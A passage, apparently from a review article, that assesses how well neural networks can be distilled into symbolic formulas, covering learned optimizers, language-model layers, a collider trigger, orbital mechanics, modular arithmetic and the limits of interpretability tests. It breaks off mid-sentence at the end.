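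Agents could also send their formulas to other agents, which then retrained their networks to imitate them. In a small environment, agents that did this lived longer, but the researchers had supplied the useful knowledge by permitting only one formula, "move to the most grass". The benefit disappeared in a larger environment with the full range of formulas.

### Reading the weights or fitting the behavior

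MIPS and RASP decompilation use the network's internals, while Verma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use only its inputs and actions. Fitting to behavior is more flexible because it works with any type of teacher and lets the researcher choose the program's language. How well it works depends mainly on how many inputs matter and how long the program has to be, so even a large network can have a short program if it behaves simply. But the search always returns its best candidate, even if no short program describes the teacher, and the program is reliable only for the kinds of input the researcher sampled.

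Reading the weights requires access to the network and a design that the method can handle, but it produces a program whose parts correspond to parts of the network. For example, the carry in the addition program matches a division among the recorded hidden states, and each line of a RASP program matches a path through the transformer. This correspondence is stronger evidence about the network's internal computation than matching outputs, especially when researchers have intervened on those parts. It isn't conclusive, because simplification and pruning can discard parts of the computation, and the 90% criterion compares only outputs.

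All the networks involved are small:

| Study | Largest network successfully distilled | Source of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent, seven numbers in the hidden state | Weights and hidden states |
| Huang and colleagues | Transformer with four layers, roughly 3 million weights | Weights |
| Verma and colleagues | Three layers of 600 units, plus smaller ones | Behavior |
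| Wang and colleagues | 300 weights | Behavior |

The figure of 3 million is an estimate from the transformer's dimensions. Large language models have billions of weights and learn many tasks at once, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program. They think it is more likely that a model contains separate programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found that some attention heads in language models copy text the same way the extracted copying program does.

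## Measuring how much performance survives

A distilled formula can pass one test of performance and fail another. From easiest to hardest, researchers can measure:

1. How well the formula matches the teacher on recorded inputs that the search didn't use.
2. How well it matches the teacher on the inputs that arise once the formula is running.
3. How well the whole system does its job with the formula in place.
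4. How well the system does its job out of distribution, on tasks unlike those in training.

The order is only approximate, because a formula can do poorly on fidelity and still do well on performance.

### How errors build up

As the unstable turbulence simulations showed, a formula that does well on recorded inputs can still fail when its output affects its next input. Suppose the output is too high by 0.001 at every step, and the system multiplies any error it already has by a before the next step. After n steps, the total error is

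0.001 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

| a | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | about 138 |

A test on recorded inputs would give the same score in all three cases. Chaotic systems behave like the third case until the error is as large as the system's whole range. Tan and colleagues note that small errors in their Lorenz model grow exponentially because the system is chaotic.

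A learned optimizer is probably more tolerant of errors. At each step it receives a new gradient computed at the current weights, so it can often correct an earlier mistake.

### A comparison across learned algorithms

Goldie and colleagues made the only broad comparison between symbolic distillation and its alternatives. They studied four learned algorithms for reinforcement learning:

- LPO, the drift function that Lu and colleagues had distilled by hand.
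- No Features, an optimizer that reads a weight, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient.
- OPEN, an optimizer that also reads such things as how far training has progressed and how active each neuron is. It comes in versions with and without a recurrent memory.
- LPG, the recurrent rule that reads an agent's experience backward.

They produced these algorithms in up to five ways. They meta-trained a network, copied it into a second network of the same size and a third with layers half as wide, and distilled it into a formula with PySR. They also had o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, write the algorithm as code, starting from a hand-designed algorithm and revising the code after each score.

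The researchers meta-trained LPO and the optimizers without memory on either Ant, the four-legged robot, or four MinAtar games. They then tested each result on ten environments: the four games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game called Craftax-Classic. Each test used 16 random seeds.

| Algorithm | Inputs | Distilled formula | Language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
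| LPO | 2 | about as good as the network | worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | 8 | poor, with some invalid numbers | best of the five methods |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | failed, with some invalid numbers | failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | not tried | better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | 19 | not tried | not tried |

NaNs, the invalid numbers a computer returns after an undefined calculation, appeared when the researchers applied optimizer formulas distilled after MinAtar training to new tasks. The main plots omit these cases, so a reader who only skims the plots could miss the worst failures.

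The LPO result agrees with Lu and colleagues' success with DPO. However, the formula from the MinAtar version, as printed, breaks two of the three Mirror Learning conditions because it can be negative and its slope at r = 1 is not zero. Unless the surrounding code corrects this, the formula lacks the theoretical guarantee, and measuring returns alone wouldn't reveal that.

The optimizer formulas show how completely a search can fail. With constants combined, the one distilled from OPEN after training on Ant is roughly

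update = −0.00041 − 0.00014 × noise

This formula doesn't include the gradient's direction, so it can't determine which way to move a weight. Apart from the noise, each of the four printed optimizer formulas gives updates of only one sign. Goldie and colleagues say that the search couldn't explore so many inputs and settled on almost constant formulas. A constant near the teacher's average output has a fairly low squared error, so it can score better than a more complicated formula that is wrong. For No Features on Ant, the teacher itself had failed to learn, so it had no useful behavior to copy.

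A preference for short formulas doesn't explain these failures. The researchers allowed formulas of up to 60 nodes for an optimizer and chose the one with the lowest error, because this consistently gave better returns than PySR's default choice.

They didn't try to distill the recurrent algorithms into formulas. With a 20-step window like the one Zheng and colleagues used, LPG's 19 inputs would become 380 variables and OPEN's 20 would become 400. It might help to distill the rule that updates the memory instead, as Schönfeld and colleagues did. OPEN's memory holds 16 numbers in the MinAtar version, so each formula would still have about 36 inputs, and the search had trouble with eight.

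Even distilling recurrent OPEN into another network went badly, so the difficulty isn't unique to formulas. The researchers distilled it on sequences of 20 or 100 steps, but OPEN may run for tens of thousands of steps when it trains an agent.

The 16 seeds show only how much results vary between runs of agent training. The researchers meta-trained each algorithm only once in each setting, so we can't tell how much results would vary between runs of meta-training. The main evidence that LPO can be distilled automatically comes from two teachers, one for Ant and one for MinAtar.

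### Asking a language model instead

Goldie and colleagues conclude that when a good hand-designed algorithm exists as a starting point, prompting a language model is almost always better than symbolic distillation. Their evidence is more mixed. The model's replacements for LPO did well on new tasks partly because they stayed close to PPO. In a sample conversation, PPO's penalty scored 0.970, and the proposal the researchers list as best for Ant scored 0.975. The researchers also tuned the learning rate of the model's optimizers for each test environment, but did not do this for the learned optimizers.

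However, o3-mini dates from early 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. A current model would probably do better, perhaps even with OPEN's many inputs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) and *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* both use language models to develop reinforcement learning algorithms, but nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with symbolic distillation.

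### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues tested distillation on a much larger network, the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 layers contains an MLP, a small network that turns 1,536 numbers into 1,536 others. That is far too many inputs for PySR, so the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce the inputs to 32 dimensions and the outputs to eight. PySR then searched for eight formulas per layer, each with up to 32 variables.

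The researchers measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose as the researchers replaced layers, starting with the least important.

| Layers changed | Formulas | PCA only | MLPs removed | Gain in speed with formulas |
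|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Replacing four layers also saved 10.7% of the memory and stayed within the 3-point loss that the researchers suggest as a budget.

The "PCA only" column gives results for the original MLP with compressed inputs and outputs. For one layer, performance fell as much as it did with the formulas, so compression explains essentially all of the drop. PCA keeps the directions that vary most, but later layers may depend on directions that vary little. Compression explains little of the drop for the model's second layer, where PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8 points and the formulas raised it by 1,982.

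Replacing one layer causes only a small loss, mostly because the chosen layer's MLP contributes little to the model's performance. Removing that MLP altogether causes a loss of only 0.565, and the formulas recovered about a fifth of that.

Errors also built up from layer to layer. Replacing the ten least important layers one at a time raised perplexity by a combined 4.9 points on the validation text, while replacing them all together raised it by 19.7 points on the test text. Tan and colleagues had fitted each layer's formulas to data from the intact model, but when the layers were replaced together, formulas in later layers received inputs altered by the earlier ones. Training the rest of the model around the formulas might recover some of the lost performance, but the researchers leave that to future work.

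Using a smaller model may be a better way to gain speed. With five layers replaced, Qwen had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had the same perplexity and processed 6,048. The researchers place the versions with one to seven replaced layers on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity, but by their own figures only those with one to four belong there. Comparisons between the models are rough because perplexities aren't strictly comparable when models divide text into tokens differently.

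### A formula for the Large Hadron Collider

Distillation has worked much better for detecting unusual particle collisions. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces 40 million collisions per second, far too many to record. A first filter, the Level-1 Trigger, accepts or rejects each one within a few microseconds and keeps roughly 100,000 per second.

*Distillation of a Normalising Flow into a Compact Symbolic Expression* (Bollhalder, Canelli and colleagues, 2026) uses SymbolNet to distill a network with 2.6 million parameters into a formula. The network estimates how probable a collision is under known physics, since a very improbable collision might be a sign of a new particle. An earlier study had distilled the same network into a small network.

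The researchers trained all three models only on simulated collisions that follow known physics, then tested them out of distribution on four hypothetical kinds of particle. The table shows the share of new-particle collisions each model flags when it also flags one in 1,000 ordinary collisions.

| Simulated particle | Teacher | Small network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 1.66 ± 0.05% | 1.57 ± 0.08% | 1.99 ± 0.24% |
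| Neutral, decaying to four leptons | 12.91 ± 0.85% | 12.45 ± 1.34% | 14.86 ± 1.28% |
| Neutral, decaying to two taus | 2.75 ± 0.13% | 2.70 ± 0.14% | 3.06 ± 0.36% |
| Charged | 2.70 ± 0.21% | 2.70 ± 0.16% | 3.18 ± 0.41% |

The formula has the highest rate in every row, but its lead is about as large as the variation between training runs. Concluding that the formula matches the teacher is therefore safer than concluding that it performs better.

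The trigger runs on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Bollhalder and colleagues don't report the teacher's hardware requirements, so the available comparison is with the small network. Its 8-bit version keeps its full accuracy, while the 3-bit version is smaller and faster.

| | Small network, 8-bit | Small network, 3-bit | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables | 54,740 | 15,720 | 14,049 |
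| Flip-flops | 23,693 | 8,160 | 4,785 |
| Arithmetic (DSP) blocks | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Memory blocks | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Delay | 51.9 ns | 27.1 ns | 42.8 ns |

The formula needs about a quarter as many lookup tables as the 8-bit network, plus a few blocks that the network doesn't use. Rounding the formula's numbers to fit the chip hardly affected detection.

The formula and the teacher were equally good at finding new particles, but fidelity was much lower than that might suggest. When each flagged one in 1,000 ordinary collisions, the formula raised only about 75% of the teacher's false alarms. At one in 100,000, the overlap was 56%. This may be fine for a physicist who wants a sensitive filter, but it would matter to someone who had studied the teacher's false alarms and expected the formula to produce the same ones.

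This formula had 57 inputs available and uses 30 of them, many more than the optimizers that Goldie and colleagues' search failed on. SymbolNet succeeded with this many inputs partly because it adjusts a formula by gradient descent instead of testing random changes to a tree. Its formula could also be longer, with 577 operations, while the optimizer formulas could have at most 60 nodes. A formula with many inputs can therefore be accurate, but it may have to be long.

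### Whether formulas generalize better than networks

Zheng et al. and Chen et al. have suggested that symbolic rules transfer to new tasks better than networks do. The dark matter formula, the Lorenz equations and the race-car programs all outperformed their teachers in unfamiliar conditions. But Zheng et al.'s formulas did slightly worse than their teachers on a deeper network than the one used for distillation.

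*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (Alford, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on both sides. The researchers trained a network to predict how long three planets can orbit a star before two of them come dangerously close or one escapes. The network first simulates 10,000 orbits and reduces the results to ten features, each combining two variables. A second part predicts the planets' survival time from the average and variation of each feature, and the researchers distilled that part with PySR. They also ran PySR directly on the simulation data, without a teacher.

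The table gives the typical error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means being wrong by a factor of about ten. It also shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a system would survive for a billion orbits.

| Test systems | Network | Distilled equation | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 1.12, 87% | 1.34, 81% | 1.22, 78% |
| Random orbits | 1.26, 84% | 1.42, 72% | 1.34, 62% |
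| Regular grid of orbits | 1.74, 73% | 1.52, 60% | 1.57, 80% |

Alford and colleagues say that the equation generalizes more robustly than the network. Its lower error on the grid supports this, but it predicted survival less accurately there, wrongly classifying 54% of the stable systems as unstable, compared with 33% for the network. A different cutoff might fix much of this, because the equation was slightly better at ranking systems by stability. On random orbits, which also differ from the training data, the network did better on both measures.

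The equation also made useful predictions for systems with five planets, although it was biased when the planets were close together. Equations from direct search extrapolated less well to those systems, which suggests that the teacher helped. In the table, however, direct search has a lower error than distillation on two of the three test sets.

Even when a formula does generalize better than its teacher, the reason may not be that it is a formula:

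- Copying a network can improve it. In Goldie and colleagues' LPO tests, students that were themselves networks often gained slightly on new tasks too.
- A program may use fewer inputs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) reports that networks can also generalize on the usual benchmarks if they receive inputs as sparse as those of the programs. This could explain some of the race-car result, since the acceleration program used two of 29 sensors.
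- A smaller model may suit a small dataset. Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, distilled networks that predict properties of molecules and materials. On a dataset of 642 molecules, a student with 389 adjustable parameters had a lower test error than one with 3,159 (1.16 against 1.40 kcal/mol). Across their three problems, the teachers were generally more accurate than the formulas.

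A formula probably generalizes better than the network it was distilled from when the network has overfitted and the formula is close to the true law. There is little reason to expect an advantage when the formula only roughly approximates a complicated network. Goldie and colleagues conclude that symbolic distillation is unlikely to improve performance. A fair test would give the network and the formula the same inputs and include a small network distilled from the same teacher.

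### Results across studies

The table brings together results from different kinds of component. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Component | Inputs | Memory | Fidelity | Result with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO drift function | 2 | none | – | about the same |
| Lorenz network | 3 | none | – | worse on the training trajectory, better on new ones |
| Best LSTM optimizer | 3, over recent steps | fixed window | R² 0.88 | loss rose from 0.08 to 0.09 |
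| LSTM optimizer with raw gradients | 1, over 20 steps | fixed window | R² about 0.5 in separate tests | loss rose from 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Atmospheric memory in Lorenz-96 | 7 | equations update it | R² 0.86 | error in values rose from 0.007 to 0.009 |
| No Features optimizer | 8 | running averages | – | poor or invalid |
| OPEN without recurrent memory | 20 | running averages | – | failed |
| Planetary stability | 20 | none | – | error rose from 1.12 to 1.34 |
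| Race-car controller | 29 | recent readings | – | 13% slower on the easier track, but finished new tracks |
| One language model layer | 32, after compression | none | – | perplexity rose from 10.79 to 11.24 |
| Collider trigger | 57 | none | 56–75% of the same false alarms | about the same |
| LPG and recurrent OPEN | 380–400, over 20 steps | recurrent | – | not tried |

Performance usually survives when a component has few inputs and either needs no memory or receives a good summary of the past. With more inputs, the successful cases relied on compression, a very long formula or a program that ignored most of the inputs.

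Replacing only part of a component is another option. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) modeled an industrial robot with one network for its mass and potential energy and another for friction and other losses. They distilled the whole model into formulas and also made hybrids that keep some neural parts. They point out that energy loss in complex machines rarely follows a simple formula, so a hybrid makes sense here.

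Published cases almost certainly overstate how often distillation works, partly because researchers who find no useful formula have little to publish. Researchers also tend to choose components that look easy to distill, and many design the network to be distilled. Tan and colleagues replaced the language model layers that mattered least, and Wang and colleagues kept only artificial creatures that usually took the most rewarding action. Some results also depend on adjustments made after distillation, such as the retrained constants in Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50 rule.

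Few studies report how many attempts failed, which is needed to estimate a success rate. Michaud and colleagues report that their method failed on about half of its tasks, even though the networks were tiny and had learned those tasks perfectly. The failure rate is probably higher for components not designed for distillation.

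## Testing whether the formula is the true mechanism

People make three claims about a distilled formula, each of which can be true without the next: that it gives the network's outputs, that it describes how the network computes them, and that it is the law of the system that produced the training data.

For example, the force pulling a pendulum back toward the center is sin x in suitable units, where x is its angle in radians. Suppose a network trains only on swings of up to 0.1 radians and learns to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with one unit for each direction. This expression equals x for every angle.

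| Formula | Gives the network's outputs? | Describes its computation? | Law of the pendulum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | yes | no | no |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | yes | yes | no |
| sin x | only for small swings | no | yes |

Within the training range, x and sin x differ by less than 0.0002, so a search could easily return either. At 2 radians, the network outputs 2, but the true force is 0.91.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

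Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used planetary motion to test the claim about laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. The network read the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

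The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law, in which the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The network's outputs were positions, so they first had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a new task:

1. They trained it to output the size of the force, using 9,000 systems with two bodies each and two moments from each of 1,000 test systems.
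2. They recorded its predictions for the test systems at the 5,000 moments most similar to the training examples.
3. They drew 1,000 of these predictions at random and ran PySR on them, with the true masses and distance as inputs.
4. They repeated the draw and the search until they had five formulas.

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
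| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a control, the researchers replaced the transformer with a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted from the two most similar training examples. The same search then returned Newton's law for all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions are good.

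Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This can't be literally true, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and its prediction for one planet doesn't depend on which other points are in the sample. A more likely explanation is that no short formula fits the network's force predictions well, so each search returned a different poor fit. Knowing how well the five formulas fit would help settle this, but the researchers don't report it.

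### What fine-tuning does to the inference

The five formulas describe the fine-tuned network, which has different weights from the one that predicted orbits. Even if the search had found Newton's law, the network might have learned it from the force values during fine-tuning. The search didn't find the law, which may be because the original network lacked it or because fine-tuning failed to bring it out.

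Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because they think a network that represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities should easily learn any simple function of those quantities from a few examples. Their result is good evidence that this network doesn't learn such functions easily, but weaker evidence about how it predicts positions.

They also tried three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without any fine-tuning. The prompt gave a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor. These models can state Newton's law, so a network that fails the test may still contain the law but not apply it to an unfamiliar task.

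Another problem with the main experiment is that the orbit alone isn't enough to calculate the force. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy star. The two known values from each test system supply the missing information in principle, but the transformer had to learn from them through training, while the control predictor received the masses directly.

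The researchers also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. This largely avoids the problem, because both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals both masses. The search then returned m₁/e^r. This formula correctly makes the force weaker with distance, but it is still wrong, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

### A transformer that represents forces

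Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from the way Vafa and colleagues set up their transformer. They made three changes:

- **Continuous coordinates.** Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated random code for each bin. Even after training, the best linear readout of these codes had an R² of only about 0.86 with the true coordinate. Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
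- **Noisy training contexts.** With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more stable.
- **A short attention window.** They let the network see only the latest two positions.

Two positions are enough because of how Newtonian motion works. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

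r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a bends the path. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration from the planet's current location, which requires something like the law of gravity, but a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

Liu and colleagues looked for both methods with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activations, fitted to predict some quantity. These are the approximate R² values for the best probes:

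| Attention window | Force | Dimensions and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long window also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the one that fits ellipses.

The probe results for force are less conclusive than they look. Rearranging the equation above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with steps of 0.2, three successive x-coordinates might be 0.98007, 1 and 0.98007. Then (0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007)/0.04 is −0.997, close to the true acceleration of −1. A linear probe could therefore recover the horizontal and vertical components of the force from any accurate network that stores those three positions, even if the network never calculates a force. The high R² for the size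 of the force is better evidence, because the size is not a weighted sum of positions. Still, a probe shows only that information is present, and the network may not use it.

The task was also simpler than the one Vafa and colleagues set. Each system had one planet and a fixed sun, always of the same mass, so the network didn't have to learn about masses. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a transformer can represent forces when its design encourages this, much like the graph networks built to learn forces. But they didn't extract a formula, which they name as a limitation, so the experiment doesn't show that the search would now return Newton's law.

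### Odd formulas for a language model's arithmetic

A strange formula can also come from the way a researcher selects it. When Tan and colleagues distilled a small language model's arithmetic, the selection rule passed over the correct equation on three of the four tasks. For multiplication, it chose

x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The extra fraction is at least 4 in size at only four of the 900 three-digit values of x₀: 132, 223, 842 and 933. At those values, the denominator is almost zero and the fraction can reach the hundreds. The formula is therefore close to ordinary multiplication with four spikes, which fits the suspicion that the sine term reflects only a few badly wrong answers. The formula for converting temperatures has similar spikes near 52, 130 and 169 °C.

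A few wrong answers can change which formula PySR selects. Suppose a model gets 998 of 1,000 answers right and misses the other two by the same large amount. All of the correct equation's squared error comes from those two. A longer formula that also fits one of them halves the error, which is enough for PySR's default setting to reject the correct equation. The wrong answers may also come from the script Tan and colleagues used to extract the final number from the model's replies, which often included explanations. A misread reply would look like an arithmetic error.

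The fourth task was to count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. The correct equation wasn't on the front, and the selected formula ignores the last two digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to theoretical limits on counting by transformers, but those limits concern strings of arbitrary length, and there are only 64 strings of six digits. They could easily run the model on all 64 to see whether the last two digits affect its answers.

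### The clock and the pizza

A formula that always gives the right answer may not show how a network computes it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 59 hours. They studied two networks in detail, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. Both learned the task, so the formula (a + b) mod 59 describes both networks' answers.

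Both networks arrange the numbers around circles. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to combine a pair of points, which are easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°:

- **The clock algorithm** adds the angles. For 10 + 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Because the network stores coordinates instead of angles, it has to multiply them, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
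- **The pizza algorithm** averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and about a quarter of the way from the center to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again. The network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 7 and 1, because their midpoint is at the center and has no direction. The network makes up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

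Either way, the network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. For one circle, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer wins, but it does affect the scores. When the researchers isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores and the pizza formula explained about 99%. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%.

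Isolating a circle is also an intervention, because it changes the network's internal representation of the numbers. With only one circle left, the fixed-attention network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by listing its outputs for all possible inputs, but didn't explain how the network performs it.

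In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the two networks really use different algorithms. They studied the same networks but looked at groups of neurons instead of single ones. In both networks, the inputs to a group formed a flat disc, which is what adding or averaging two points on a circle produces. The clock algorithm would have produced a circle. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

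*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as using an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of the networks, a group of neurons favors answers spaced about four apart. Other groups use different spacings, and the correct answer is the one all the groups favor.

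The score differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain despite the new analysis. The two networks seem to share a method at the level of neuron groups but differ in the details, so whether they have the same mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

### One network, many explanations

A single network can have many valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can write XOR in several ways, such as "x or y, but not both" and "x without y, or y without x".

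The researchers found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, the units in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers also searched the network for matches to two ready-made algorithms. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total. In further experiments with networks of different sizes, no network had exactly one logic-gate interpretation.

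XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs, so there is little behavior for an explanation to match. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once. But a larger network that recognized handwritten digits still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

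Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that lets them do so is enough. But it matters a great deal to someone who claims to have found the mechanism.

### Interventions can mislead too

Many of those explanations had already passed an intervention test, in which researchers change an internal variable and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. The test requires a map that specifies which activations represent each variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a suitable map always exists if it can be as complicated as necessary. Its experiments found such maps even for networks that couldn't do the task.

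Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear combinations of activations isn't a sufficient safeguard. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model to record whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. Nothing else in the model reads this neuron, so it can't affect the output.

Here is a numerical example of how the test goes wrong. Let g be the new neuron's activation, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the activation that controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are".

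| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| First sentence after the intervention | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The intervention treats g + n as one variable and copies its value from the second sentence to the first. The sum has to rise from −1.5 to 0.5, and the map divides the increase equally between g and n, which pushes n above zero and changes the verb. The subject's gender has no influence on the verb in this model, but because the verb changes, the test seems to show that gender determines whether it is singular or plural.

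Sutter and colleagues found misleading features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the imaginary model, changing g and n separately would reveal the mistake, because changing g alone does nothing. This test is harder to run in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which activations to separate.

### A test procedure

No single test can establish all three claims, but four kinds of test can rule out most of the common mistakes:

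1. **Plant a known answer.** Train a similar network on data from a known law, or use a network whose computation is known, and run the whole extraction on it. If the method misses the known answer, its failure on the real network means little. Known answers with errors added, about as large as the real network's, make a stricter test of the search. It is also worth trying an untrained network. If the method finds the proposed mechanism there too, finding it in the real network isn't evidence.

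2. **Repeat every random step.** Use new samples, new search seeds and newly trained networks, and vary them one at a time. If the formula changes with the sample or the search seed, the search is unstable or no short formula fits. If it is stable for each network but differs between networks, the networks have probably learned different functions. Repetition can't detect an error that occurs every time, such as one caused by a missing operator.

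3. **Test outside the fitted range.** Choose inputs for which the candidate formulas disagree, such as large angles for x and sin x, and compare the formulas with both the network and the real system. A formula that matches only the network describes how the network extrapolates. One that matches only the system may be the law, even though it is a poor copy of the network. This test can't separate formulas that are equal for every input, such as x and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

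4. **Intervene on internal variables.** Use each candidate formula to predict what will happen when a particular variable changes, then change it in the network. If the output doesn't respond as predicted, that account of the computation is wrong or the researcher has looked in the wrong place. Remove or change the parts of a combined variable separately, to check that the network uses each of them. Pruning a transformer before translating it into RASP already includes a test of this kind, since it replaces internal connections with constants. Passing rules out explanations that depend on unused parts, but other explanations may pass as well.

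The tests a researcher needs depend on the claim. Someone looking for a law of nature can skip the interventions, because the law doesn't depend on how a network computes it. They need new measurements of the system, though, since a network can be wrong wherever it had no data. A claim about the network's computation requires interventions, and the researcher should test at least one rival explanation the same way.

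## Judging whether a formula restores understanding

A formula can match a network's outputs, and even its internal computation, without anyone understanding why the design works. With hand-designed optimizers, people usually know what each part is for. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, point out that this knowledge has let later researchers find flaws in standard optimizers and study when they converge. AdamW, for example, exists because people noticed that Adam handled weight decay badly. Understanding a machine-found design should let a person do four similar things:

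- predict how it will behave in a setting nobody has tried
- say why it works
- repair it when it misbehaves
- carry the idea over to another algorithm

Any formula, even a messy one, helps with prediction because a reader can calculate its output. The other abilities depend much more on how the formula is written.

### Two formulas for the same kind of loss

DPO and the formula that Goldie and colleagues obtained with PySR are a good test case. Lu and colleagues wrote DPO to capture two named features. Both formulas replace a drift function that researchers meta-trained on Ant, and both should meet three conditions: the penalty is never negative, it is zero when the probability ratio r is 1, and it is flat at that point.

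Checking DPO takes a few lines. The penalty is never negative, because a ReLU never returns a negative number. It is zero at r = 1, because r − 1 and log r are both zero there and tanh(0) = 0. For positive advantages, the slope of the expression inside the ReLU is A − A/cosh²((r − 1)A/α), which is also zero at r = 1 because cosh(0) = 1. The same argument works for negative advantages.

With its constants rounded to two figures, the automatic formula is

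f(r, A) = −[tanh(tanh²(log r)) + (−0.99 log r)²] / D

D = min( tanh(|A| tanh(−0.19)), min(A − 0.50, r − 1, −0.53) / (|(−0.80)²| / |0.50|) )

The check now takes several steps:

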